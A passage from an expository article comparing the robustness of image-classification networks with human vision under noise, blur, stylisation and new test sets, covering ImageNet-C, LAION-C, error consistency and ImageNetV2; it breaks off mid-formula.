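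His results for darkening are more favourable to the networks. ResNet-50 still labelled about half the photographs correctly after he reduced their average brightness from 151 to 18, on a scale up to 255. This result doesn't make the network fit for driving at night, because cameras also produce noise in poor light, and noise was among the hardest distortions for the networks in all these experiments.

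The second premise is therefore false for the convolutional networks of 2012 to 2016 under most of the degradations tested. These networks matched or beat people on clear photographs but did worse than people when the same kinds of photograph had moderate noise or blur.

### Networks trained on the distortion

A network trained only on clear photographs might fail on noisy ones because its training included no noise. Geirhos and colleagues therefore trained new ResNet-50 networks with 16 outputs from scratch on distorted images. They trained one network for each of nine conditions, such as blur or the uniform noise described above, using only images from that condition. The strength of the distortion varied over the same range in training as in the tests.

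One condition was salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. To a person it looks much like uniform noise, since both cover the picture in speckle. The table gives accuracy in per cent at one intermediate strength of each distortion. The last two networks in the table were each trained on eight conditions.

| Observer | Clear, colour | Blur | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
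|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5 | 49.8 | 45.6 | not measured |
| Trained on clear colour images | 96.7 | 21.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Trained on blur | 86.1 | 92.6 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Trained on uniform noise | 8.1 | 20.6 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Trained on salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Trained on all but uniform noise | 95.5 | 91.4 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| Trained on all but salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9 | 90.7 | 71.5 | 13.6 |

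Each specialised network did far better than people on its own distortion, so the noisy and blurred pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects. The network trained on clear images scored 6.2% in uniform noise, which is no better than guessing. At these strengths, the degraded images were difficult for that network mainly because they were *out-of-distribution*, or unlike its training images, rather than because information had been lost.

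But training on one kind of noise barely helped with the other. The network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on that noise and 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, while the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise. The researchers have no formal human results for salt-and-pepper noise, though their informal comparisons suggest that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise.

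The two networks trained only on noisy images also could not label clear photographs. Every image they had trained on was grey and at 30% contrast, so sharp, colourful pictures were outside their training distribution.

Training a network on many distortions improved its accuracy on those distortions but hardly improved it on a new one. The network trained on all the tested distortions except uniform noise scored 11.0% on uniform noise, even though its training included salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that engineers can't solve the problem by training on every distortion, because there are unlimited possible distortions.

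Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks did worse than people, whereas the specialist networks of Geirhos and colleagues did better. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Dodge and Karam fine-tuned on 250 images, while Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch on roughly 250,000, about a fifth of ImageNet.

Later work weakened the pessimistic conclusion. Rusak, Schott and colleagues found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that training with properly tuned Gaussian and speckle noise also improves performance on corruptions absent from training. A ResNet-50 trained this way matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, a standard test with 15 kinds of artificial corruption.

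Why did noise training transfer there and not in 2018? *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) suggests that a network memorises noise of a single fixed strength, and so varies the strength during training. That can't be the whole answer, because the 2018 networks trained on several strengths too. Another difference that may matter is that the specialists had no clear, full-contrast pictures to train on, but the networks that did have them still failed on the noise left out of training. The exact training recipe evidently makes a large difference, so "noise training doesn't generalise" is too strong a summary.

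### Texture and shape

Researchers have proposed several reasons why networks lose accuracy so fast, and the best known is that they recognise objects by texture more than by shape. Noise alters a cat's fur at every pixel but leaves its outline roughly in place, so a network that relies on the fur will lose more accuracy than a person who relies on the outline.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which the two cues disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. All 1,280 images combined objects and textures that four networks had each recognised correctly in separate pictures. Ten people and the four networks then sorted the images into the same 16 categories as before. The researchers told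 the people that there was no right answer and didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions.

The score includes only answers that match either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1%, VGG-16 in 17.2%, GoogLeNet in 31.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. The networks usually chose the texture instead, for example by classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

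The researchers then tried to change the preference. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the outlines but makes texture useless as a guide to the category. A ResNet-50 trained on this set, called Stylized-ImageNet, chose the shape in 81% of cases. It was also more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 under almost every distortion in the test, including noise, although it had trained on none of them. A ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary and repainted images together had an overall error score of 69.3 on ImageNet-C, against 76.7 for the ordinary network, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was lower, at 74.6% against 76.1%.

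Blur was the one distortion that hurt the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet more than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Blur removes fine texture but preserves overall form, so a network that relies on shape should tolerate it well. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. If so, it had learned crisp contours, which are only part of what people mean by shape. Style transfer also exposes a network to many unusual surfaces, which might improve robustness regardless of any change in its preference for shape.

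Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the texture bias itself. They argue that a forced choice between conflicting cues confounds the result, so they instead suppressed shape, texture and colour under controlled conditions and measured how people and networks responded. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mainly on *local* shape, such as the curve of an ear, and newer designs and training methods reduce that reliance considerably.

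The two findings conflict less than their titles do. Both are compatible with networks relying more on small details than on the arrangement of the whole object, and noise easily spoils such details. The narrower claim that networks use texture instead of shape is now doubtful.

### Fine detail and unused cues

A related explanation is that the networks depend on high spatial frequencies. These carry an image's fine detail, while low frequencies carry its broad areas of light and dark. Blur removes high frequencies and noise adds spurious ones, as Dodge and Karam observe, so a network that depends on them should do poorly on both kinds of image. The results fit this explanation, with the ResNet-50 trained on clear images scoring 21.1% on blurred images, against 49.8% for people.

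High-pass filtering removes the broad areas of an image and keeps the fine detail. A network that depended only on fine detail should do well on such images, but the same ResNet-50 scored 18.9%, compared with 48.5% for people. Filtered images are also very faint, which may have lowered the scores. Still, the network seems to need fine detail to appear in its usual setting, and dependence on high frequencies can't by itself account for the failures.

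The third explanation is that training puts little pressure on a network to learn backup cues. Geirhos and colleagues ask, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" A photograph of a cat contains many clues to the answer, including the fur, the ears, the outline and the sofa. Once a network can classify almost every training image correctly by the fur, learning the outline as well hardly reduces the error further, even though the outline would be a useful backup in noise.

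Two of their results support this. The first comes from BagNets, networks designed to use only small patches of the image, without relating distant parts to each other. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, so small patches are enough for much of the ordinary benchmark. The same design reached only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it.

The second result comes from networks that can use the whole image. The standard ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ordinary ImageNet images and 16.4% on the repainted ones. The network trained on repainted images reached 79.0% on those and 82.6% on the ordinary ones. It had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet, which may partly explain the 82.6%. The 79.0% shows that this design of network can learn to label most of the pictures from the shapes left after repainting, though ordinary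 training hadn't taught it to do so from those shapes alone.

This is the most useful of the three explanations for judging the premise because it accounts for both high accuracy on clear images and poor accuracy on degraded ones. A network with one good cue scores about as well on clear images as a network with three, so their benchmark scores don't show the difference until the first cue is missing.

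Human vision may also have mechanisms that these networks lack. Geirhos and colleagues (2017) point to contrast gain control, by which the visual system adjusts its response to local contrast. They also speculate that people perceive noise as a layer in front of the object, while a network treats it as part of the object's surface. The experiments above don't test either idea directly. The specialised networks were ordinary ResNets, and they could handle strong noise without such mechanisms after training on it. But these mechanisms may be what lets people handle noise they haven't practised on.

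### Objections to the comparison

Using 16 categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000 helps both people and networks, which weakens the objection that these results can't overturn a claim about the larger task. People no longer make errors because they forgot a category or didn't know it, as they did on ImageNet, and a network that mistakes one terrier for another still scores a correct "dog". The 16 categories are also closer to what a driver needs.

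Adding up probabilities did not cause the networks' collapse either. The ResNet-50 trained directly on the 16 categories did not need this step, and it performed at chance in uniform noise. In Dodge and Karam's first study, people kept their lead over the networks even on dog breeds, which are about the least favourable categories for people.

The unnaturally short viewing time of 200 milliseconds is a second objection, but it put people at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did better than the networks in noise and blur. Geirhos and colleagues chose it because their networks process an image in a single pass from input to output, whereas the brain can send signals back and process the image again. People may also have done worse than they could because the researchers mixed all the noise levels at random, and people tend to do better when each level comes in a block.

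The short display does cast doubt on the comparisons that networks won. On clear colour images, people scored 88.5% and the ResNet-50 trained on such images scored 96.7%, but according to the 2017 paper, practised people with unlimited time would equal the networks. Networks trained on one kind of noise had a large lead over people on that noise, which might also shrink if people could look for several seconds. A driver's situation is somewhere between a short display and unlimited time, because a driver has little time but sees a moving picture. None of these experiments used video.

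The most serious objection to these comparisons is that people have spent their lives looking through rain, mist and dirty windows, while the networks had trained on clear photographs. Dodge and Karam criticize Geirhos and colleagues' 2017 study on this point, saying that testing networks without fine-tuning gives people an unfair advantage. The retraining experiment partly supports this criticism, because training a network on a distortion was enough for it to outperform people on that distortion.

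Geirhos and colleagues reply that people also did better on distortions they can't have practised, such as eidolons. But eidolons imitate peripheral vision, with which everyone has a lifetime's experience. High-pass filtering is a better example, because people hardly ever see a scene without its broad areas of light and dark, yet they still scored two and a half times as high as the network trained on clear images. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a network trained on eight conditions did very poorly on a ninth. However, a lifetime of varied weather provides more practice than eight artificial conditions, so these experiments can't show whether people generalise better by nature or have just had a richer training set.

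That question matters for explaining human vision and for deciding how to train future networks, but much less for the second premise, which compares people and networks as they are. A driver facing an unfamiliar kind of poor visibility has a lifetime of practice to draw on, while the networks that first matched people on ImageNet had no such practice.

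## Whether training on web-scale data closed the gap with people

The networks that did worse than people in noise and blur had learned from about 1.3 million photographs, nearly all of them clear. Many later networks learned from hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web, some of which are blurred, grainy, foggy or badly compressed. If the older networks failed mainly because degraded images were unfamiliar, these *web-scale models* might do better without special training for bad conditions.

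Checking whether web-scale training closed the gap with people requires a standard set of degraded images and human answers for the same images. ImageNet-C, the usual test for years, includes the images but not the human answers.

### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by using software to degrade ImageNet's validation photographs. It has 15 kinds of corruption: three of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four classed as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four classed as digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severities, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want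 to measure how networks handle corruptions they haven't been trained on.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. The benchmark therefore divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues. If E(s, c) is a network's top-1 error on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

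CE(c) = [sum over s of E(s, c)] / [sum over s of E_AlexNet(s, c)].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

A network can lower its mCE simply by making fewer errors on all images, including clear ones. The relative version subtracts each network's error on clear images first, so that it compares how much accuracy the corruption costs:

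relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − E(clean))] / [sum over s of (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean))].

Suppose AlexNet gets 44% of clear images wrong, and 55, 62, 70, 78 and 85% at the five severities of fog. A newer network gets 24% of clear images wrong, and 36, 43, 51, 60 and 70% in fog. The errors in fog add up to 350 for AlexNet and 260 for the newer network, so the newer network's corruption error is 260/350, or 74%. Subtracting the clean error once for each severity leaves 130 for AlexNet and 140 for the newer network, so its relative corruption error is 140/130, or 108%. The newer network makes about a quarter fewer errors in fog, but it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet does when going from clear images to foggy ones.

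The real results look much the same. All figures in the table are in per cent.

| Network | Error on clear images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clear images fell by 45% and the mCE by 23%, while the relative mCE rose by 5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed and that the "superhuman" classifiers were "decidedly subhuman". They reported no human results, so their comparison with people depends on studies such as Dodge and Karam's.

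Which score to use depends on the question. Someone choosing software for a foggy coast cares about errors in fog, and ResNet-50 makes about a third fewer of those than AlexNet. The relative score is better for judging whether progress on clear images made networks less sensitive to corruption. It resembles the later idea of effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict. But the relative score slightly disadvantages networks that do well on clear images, because they have more accuracy to lose. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clear images wrong, so a corruption can lower its accuracy by at most 56.5 percentage points, compared with 76.1 for ResNet-50.

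The lower rows of the table show that the stagnation didn't last. ResNeXt-50 beats ResNet-50 by only one point on clear images but by 8.5 points in mCE, and the larger ResNeXt-101 does better still. All of these networks were trained on ImageNet alone, so some of the improvement came before the use of web-scale data.

Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion test, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image gradually changed in size, as an object ahead of a moving car appears to, ResNet-18's top prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

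Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that dividing by AlexNet's errors replaces one arbitrary scale with another. A corruption counts as hard if AlexNet, a network from 2012, made many errors on it, even if people find it easy.

### Where along the scale a network fails

Both scores also add up the results at the five severities, which can hide a sudden failure. Suppose one network's accuracy at the five severities is 90, 88, 85, 30 and 12%, and another's is 80, 71, 61, 51 and 42%. Both average 61%, but the first is better for a car that stops driving when the fog reaches the fourth level, while a car that can't stop would be better off with the second.

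Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench*, a test to locate such failures. They started with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. For each combination of 100 ImageNet categories and 14 changes, they trained a small set of extra weights that pushes a picture of, say, a dog towards a picture of a dog in heavy snow. Multiplying these weights by a larger number adds more snow while leaving the dog mostly unchanged. Eight of the changes are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and the other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. A network's *failure point* for a picture is the smallest multiplier at which it gives the wrong label.

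The test covered more than 40 networks, and their ranking sometimes changed with severity. When pictures shifted towards a painting style, an ordinary vision transformer (a newer kind of network, described below) was the best of five designs at low severity but fell behind at high severity. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, abruptly failed on many pictures around a multiplier of 1.5, while DeiT3, a transformer with a newer training recipe, failed on gradually more of them. Weather mostly produced gradual failures. Cartoon style produced abrupt ones, perhaps because the networks began to label the pictures "comic book", an ImageNet category.

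Generated weather may be too easy, however. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs and compared its accuracy on generated and real bad weather. Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to a multiplier of 1.5, and even at higher settings it was better than on the real ones. They attributed this to other flaws in the real photographs, such as noise and poor image quality. But real fog often comes with poor image quality, so a test that separates the two may overstate how well a network handles both together.

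### People and 52 models in 2021

Neither benchmark includes results from people. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the 2018 comparison with newer models. They kept its twelve kinds of manipulation and added five datasets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of paintings, and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Ninety observers gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory. As before, they saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. This time several people saw the same images, so the researchers could compare errors image by image.

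Of the 52 models, 24 were ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others differed in design, training method or amount of data. Some were vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and learn which squares to relate to each other, however far apart. Another was CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with text from the web.

The best models were more accurate than people on average across the 17 datasets. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images also exceeded human accuracy. CLIP came close to it. Geirhos and colleagues found that the amount of training data had the largest effect, and that more data helped even standard convolutional networks. The best models were trained on 10 to 700 times as many images as ImageNet provides.

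Some more sophisticated methods did little or made things worse. Networks that first learned from images without labels were hardly more robust than ordinary ones, apart from three that had trained on more heavily altered images. Training against adversarial inputs made networks more sensitive to random degradation. To find out what was special about CLIP, the researchers used it to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was no more robust than usual, so better labels are unlikely to explain CLIP's robustness.

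Robustness also depends on the training method, not only on the amount of data. In tests by Dünkel and colleagues, a vision transformer that first learned from ImageNet's images without their labels was more robust than one of the same design trained with labels on a larger collection. The first had a relative corruption error of 64% and the second 72%, compared with 93% for the same design trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet. This seems to contradict the 2021 result on learning without labels, but that result came from convolutional networks and mostly older methods.

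People were still ahead on five of the 17 datasets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images with conflicting shape and texture, and blurred images. Blur is the only one of these that a car's camera often produces. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better if they saw the images for longer.

### Equal accuracy and different errors

The 2021 study also measured whether people and models fail on the same images. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of images even if they never fail on the same one. *Error consistency* corrects for this. Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong, and

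error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two observers with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. A score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than by chance.

In the first ImageNet comparison, for example, the trained annotator and GoogLeNet both failed on 30 of 1,500 images. The annotator alone failed on about 46 and the network alone on about 72, so they disagreed on about 118 images and agreed on the other 1,382 (92.1%). If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on 88.8%. Their error consistency is therefore (0.921 − 0.888)/(1 − 0.888), or about 0.30.

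On the five datasets where people were ahead, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On sketches, CLIP and a model trained on 940 million images were nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other. On the other twelve datasets, including noise and low contrast, the models had overtaken people in accuracy, but the more accurate models were no more similar to people in which images they got wrong.

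Most models failed on largely the same images, even when their designs and training methods differed. An engineer who adds a second network as a backup may therefore get less protection than expected.

### Distortions that the web lacks

By the mid-2020s the best models had nearly stopped improving on ImageNet-C, and it was unclear what their high scores meant. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for web-scale models. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, for the names of the corruptions and easily found blurred, noisy, snowy and pixelated pictures. A model trained on such a collection may recognise a blurred dog because its training data included many of them.

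They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, each at five strengths:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of a grid with an unrelated photograph of similar average colour.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- *Glitched* slides blocks of the picture sideways and shifts the colours apart.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares.
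- *Geometric shapes* covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
- *Stickers* covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

At the greatest strength, the shapes hide 93% of the object and the stickers 92%.

The researchers applied these distortions to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories, which produced about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose chat models that accept images. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose a category, with a small bonus for good performance. They practiced on different distortions, so the test distortions were new to them too. The longer viewing time addresses one objection to the earlier experiments.

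The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers.

| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
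| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 53.0 | 53.4 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 52.2 | 20.8 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The change since 2018 is large. ResNet-50, designed when people were far ahead, averages 20%, while EVA-G averages 67.5%.

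But nearly all of the models' lead comes from three distortions. On the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, EVA-G averages 77% and the best person 47%. On mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images, EVA02-L averages 63% and the best person 64%. At the greatest strength of vertical lines, people outperformed every model. Models and people roughly tie on half of the distortions, so a higher overall average doesn't mean that a model has an advantage under every unfamiliar distortion.

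The human scores are also less exact than they look. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in the table changes from column to column and is chosen from about six people. Each score comes from 300 images, so a score of 58% has a margin of error of nearly six points either way. The overall level of the scores means little, because the researchers chose distortion strengths ranging from very easy to impossible.

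Part of the models' lead may come from using the background. When stickers cover almost the whole object, some of the background still shows, and Li and colleagues think the best models probably use it. The test photographs come from ImageNet, and many of the models had their final training on ImageNet, where they could learn which backgrounds go with which objects. Guessing "boat" from a strip of water can work on the benchmark, but it would fail for a boat on a trailer.

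On average, the two chat models did about as well as the best person, but both did worse than the average person on mosaic and glitched images. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their scores can't represent those of current models.

*AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) tested models that combine video with sound, and degraded both at once, as heavy rain would. On one collection of recordings, ImageBind, a large general model that handles six kinds of input, correctly identified 52% of the clips when they were clean and 27% when they were most severely degraded. A second sensor is less useful as a backup when the same weather degrades both. The published results include no human comparison, so they can't show whether people would have lost as much accuracy.

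### How much different errors matter

On LAION-C, no model's error consistency with people was above about 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models succeed by using different strategies from people. But a low score is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people are with each other on these distortions, which the study could not measure because each image had only one human answer.

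*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model cannot keep a high error consistency with people once its accuracy is high enough. Shared failures raise the score, and a very accurate model has few failures to share. If a person gets 70% of images right and a model gets 99%, their error consistency is only about 0.05 even when the person also failed on every image the model got wrong. On the 2021 human data, the study puts the highest possible consistency at 0.674, which a model can reach only at an accuracy of 67%.

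This limit doesn't fully explain the LAION-C result. A model with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 47% for people, could reach roughly 0.6 if all its errors fell on images that people also got wrong. The models stayed well below that, so they seem to get different images wrong than people do.

The other study, by Xu and colleagues, sorts the 2021 distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. People were no better than chance in 11 of the 65 conditions, and including those in an average dilutes any comparison of errors. Among the remaining conditions, models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, had the most consistently human-like errors. Convolutional networks and vision transformers swapped ranks between mild and severe distortions. No model's errors matched a person's nearly as closely as two people's errors matched each other.

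In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images to make networks disagree. Each image made two of four networks confidently choose different categories, and 60 people were asked to choose between the two. The four networks matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because whenever one network of a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed. A better measure comes from 17 other networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All of these networks were trained on ImageNet to resist adversarial inputs, so the result may not apply to web-scale models.

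Models that make different errors from people can surprise other road users, but the difference also has a safety benefit. A model may detect a cyclist that a human driver would have missed, which makes it useful as an assistant to that driver.

### Robustness or prior exposure

In the 2018 retraining experiment, a network trained on one kind of noise became better than people on that noise but stayed near chance on another. Web-scale models could likewise be good only in conditions they have seen in training, but have seen many more of them. Geirhos and colleagues raise this possibility for CLIP, which they think had probably seen many grey and low-contrast images but few or none with the stranger distortions.

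LAION-C is the best evidence that exposure to similar images in training doesn't fully explain how well models handle distortions, although its distortions may be less novel than they seem. Li and colleagues give three reasons to think them new. They found web images that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is on a standard measure of the distance between image collections (about 70 against 40), and models do worse on LAION-C. The last reason is weak, because the researchers chose distortion strengths that would be hard, and a hard image needn't be new. Some models were also trained on a similar task, filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why they do so well when shapes or stickers hide the object.

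That explanation doesn't work for mosaics, glitches or vertical lines, where EVA02-L still scored two to four times as high as ResNet-50. Some of the progress is therefore probably real generalisation, though it is incomplete. Training one large vision transformer on the six distortions raised its accuracy from 45 to 81% on mosaics and from 51 to 94% on vertical lines. The distorted images therefore contained enough information for the higher accuracy, but the model couldn't use it until it was trained on them.

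A driver who copes with fog because of long experience is as safe as one with a natural gift for it. Similarly, if the training data contained enough fog of the right kind, someone who only wants a camera that works in fog doesn't need to care whether the model could have handled fog without those examples.

A score on familiar corruptions is an uncertain guide when the user can't tell whether a condition was in the training data. People upload photographs of misty hills more often than frames from a dirty windscreen at dusk, so a web collection with plenty of fog may have few images of fog as seen from a car. If the collection is private, outsiders can't check. Across 40 models, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66, so the two tests put roughly five out of six pairs of models in the same order.

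## When higher benchmark accuracy predicts accuracy under new conditions

The third premise, that a higher average means better performance in new conditions, combines two claims that need separate tests. The *level* claim is that a network with 90% accuracy on clear images will also have about 90% accuracy in the new condition. The *rank* claim is that if network A is more accurate than network B on clear images, it will also be more accurate than B in the new condition.

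Suppose network A scores 90% on clear images and 60% in fog, while network B scores 85% and 50%. A is more accurate in both conditions, but neither network keeps its clear-weather accuracy in fog. Someone choosing between the two could rely on the clear-weather scores, but someone who needs 80% accuracy in fog can't use either network.

### New test sets made by the old procedure

The mildest new condition is a new set of photographs of the same kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes building such sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as possible. For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, and two of them did the labelling that students had done the first time.

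For ImageNet, the researchers went back to Flickr and considered only pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals. They showed online workers grids of 48 candidates for one category and asked them to pick the pictures that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. Each grid also contained some original validation images, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. They then chose ten new pictures per category, with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the original images, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand. These 10,000 pictures are the main version of ImageNetV2.

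The table gives accuracy in per cent (top-1 for ImageNet). Random features and Fisher vectors are methods from before convolutional networks took over.

| Test | Network or method | Original images | New images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
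| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Benchmark accuracy overstated how well the networks would do on new images, even though these were clear photographs from the same website as the originals. Every network did worse on them, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain this, because it is at most about one point for a test of 10,000 images. The best ImageNet network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

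Rank survived almost intact. The best ImageNet network dropped to third place and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A network's old accuracy also predicted its new accuracy well. In percentages, the best-fitting lines were

new CIFAR-10 accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

new ImageNet accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

In these lines, each point gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. This is evidence against the common suspicion that benchmark scores are inflated because researchers, who had compared networks on the same test images for almost ten years, kept designs that happened to suit those images. If so, the later networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concede that inflation of the same size for every network would not change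 the slope.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 mainly to the new pictures being slightly harder for networks. To test how much selection matters, the researchers made two more versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of candidates. In the main version, workers had picked the average picture 73% of the time, and networks averaged 11.8 points below their original accuracy. When the researchers took only pictures that workers had picked at least 70% of the time, the average rose to 85% and the loss fell to 3.2 points. When they took the ten most frequently picked pictures in each category, the average was 93% and networks scored 2.1 points higher than on the original images.

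All three versions of ImageNetV2 contain correctly labelled pictures from the same source, yet the networks' accuracy varied by 14 points across them, about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet. In each version, accuracy on the new pictures still rose almost linearly with accuracy on the original benchmark. The accuracy of the five trained labelers hardly changed on ImageNetV2, so they evidently did not find its pictures harder.

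### Why the results form a line

A straight line in percentages can't be accurate across the whole range of scores. The CIFAR-10 formula gives a negative accuracy for any method that scored below 43% on the original images. The ImageNet formula predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%.

The fit improves on the *probit scale*, which stretches distances near 0 and 100%. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. If a change lowered every probit by 1, a network at 97.7% would fall to 84.1%, and a network at 84.1% would fall to 50%, losing two and a half times as many percentage points as the first.

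On CIFAR-10, the best network lost 2.9 points and random features lost 12.5, but their probits both fell by about 0.45 (from 2.14 to 1.70 and from 1.06 to 0.62). Recht and colleagues read the slopes above 1 as a sign that more accurate networks are more robust. On the probit scale, most of that advantage disappears on CIFAR-10.

They also offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty τ and every network a skill s, and let the network label the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's average accuracy is

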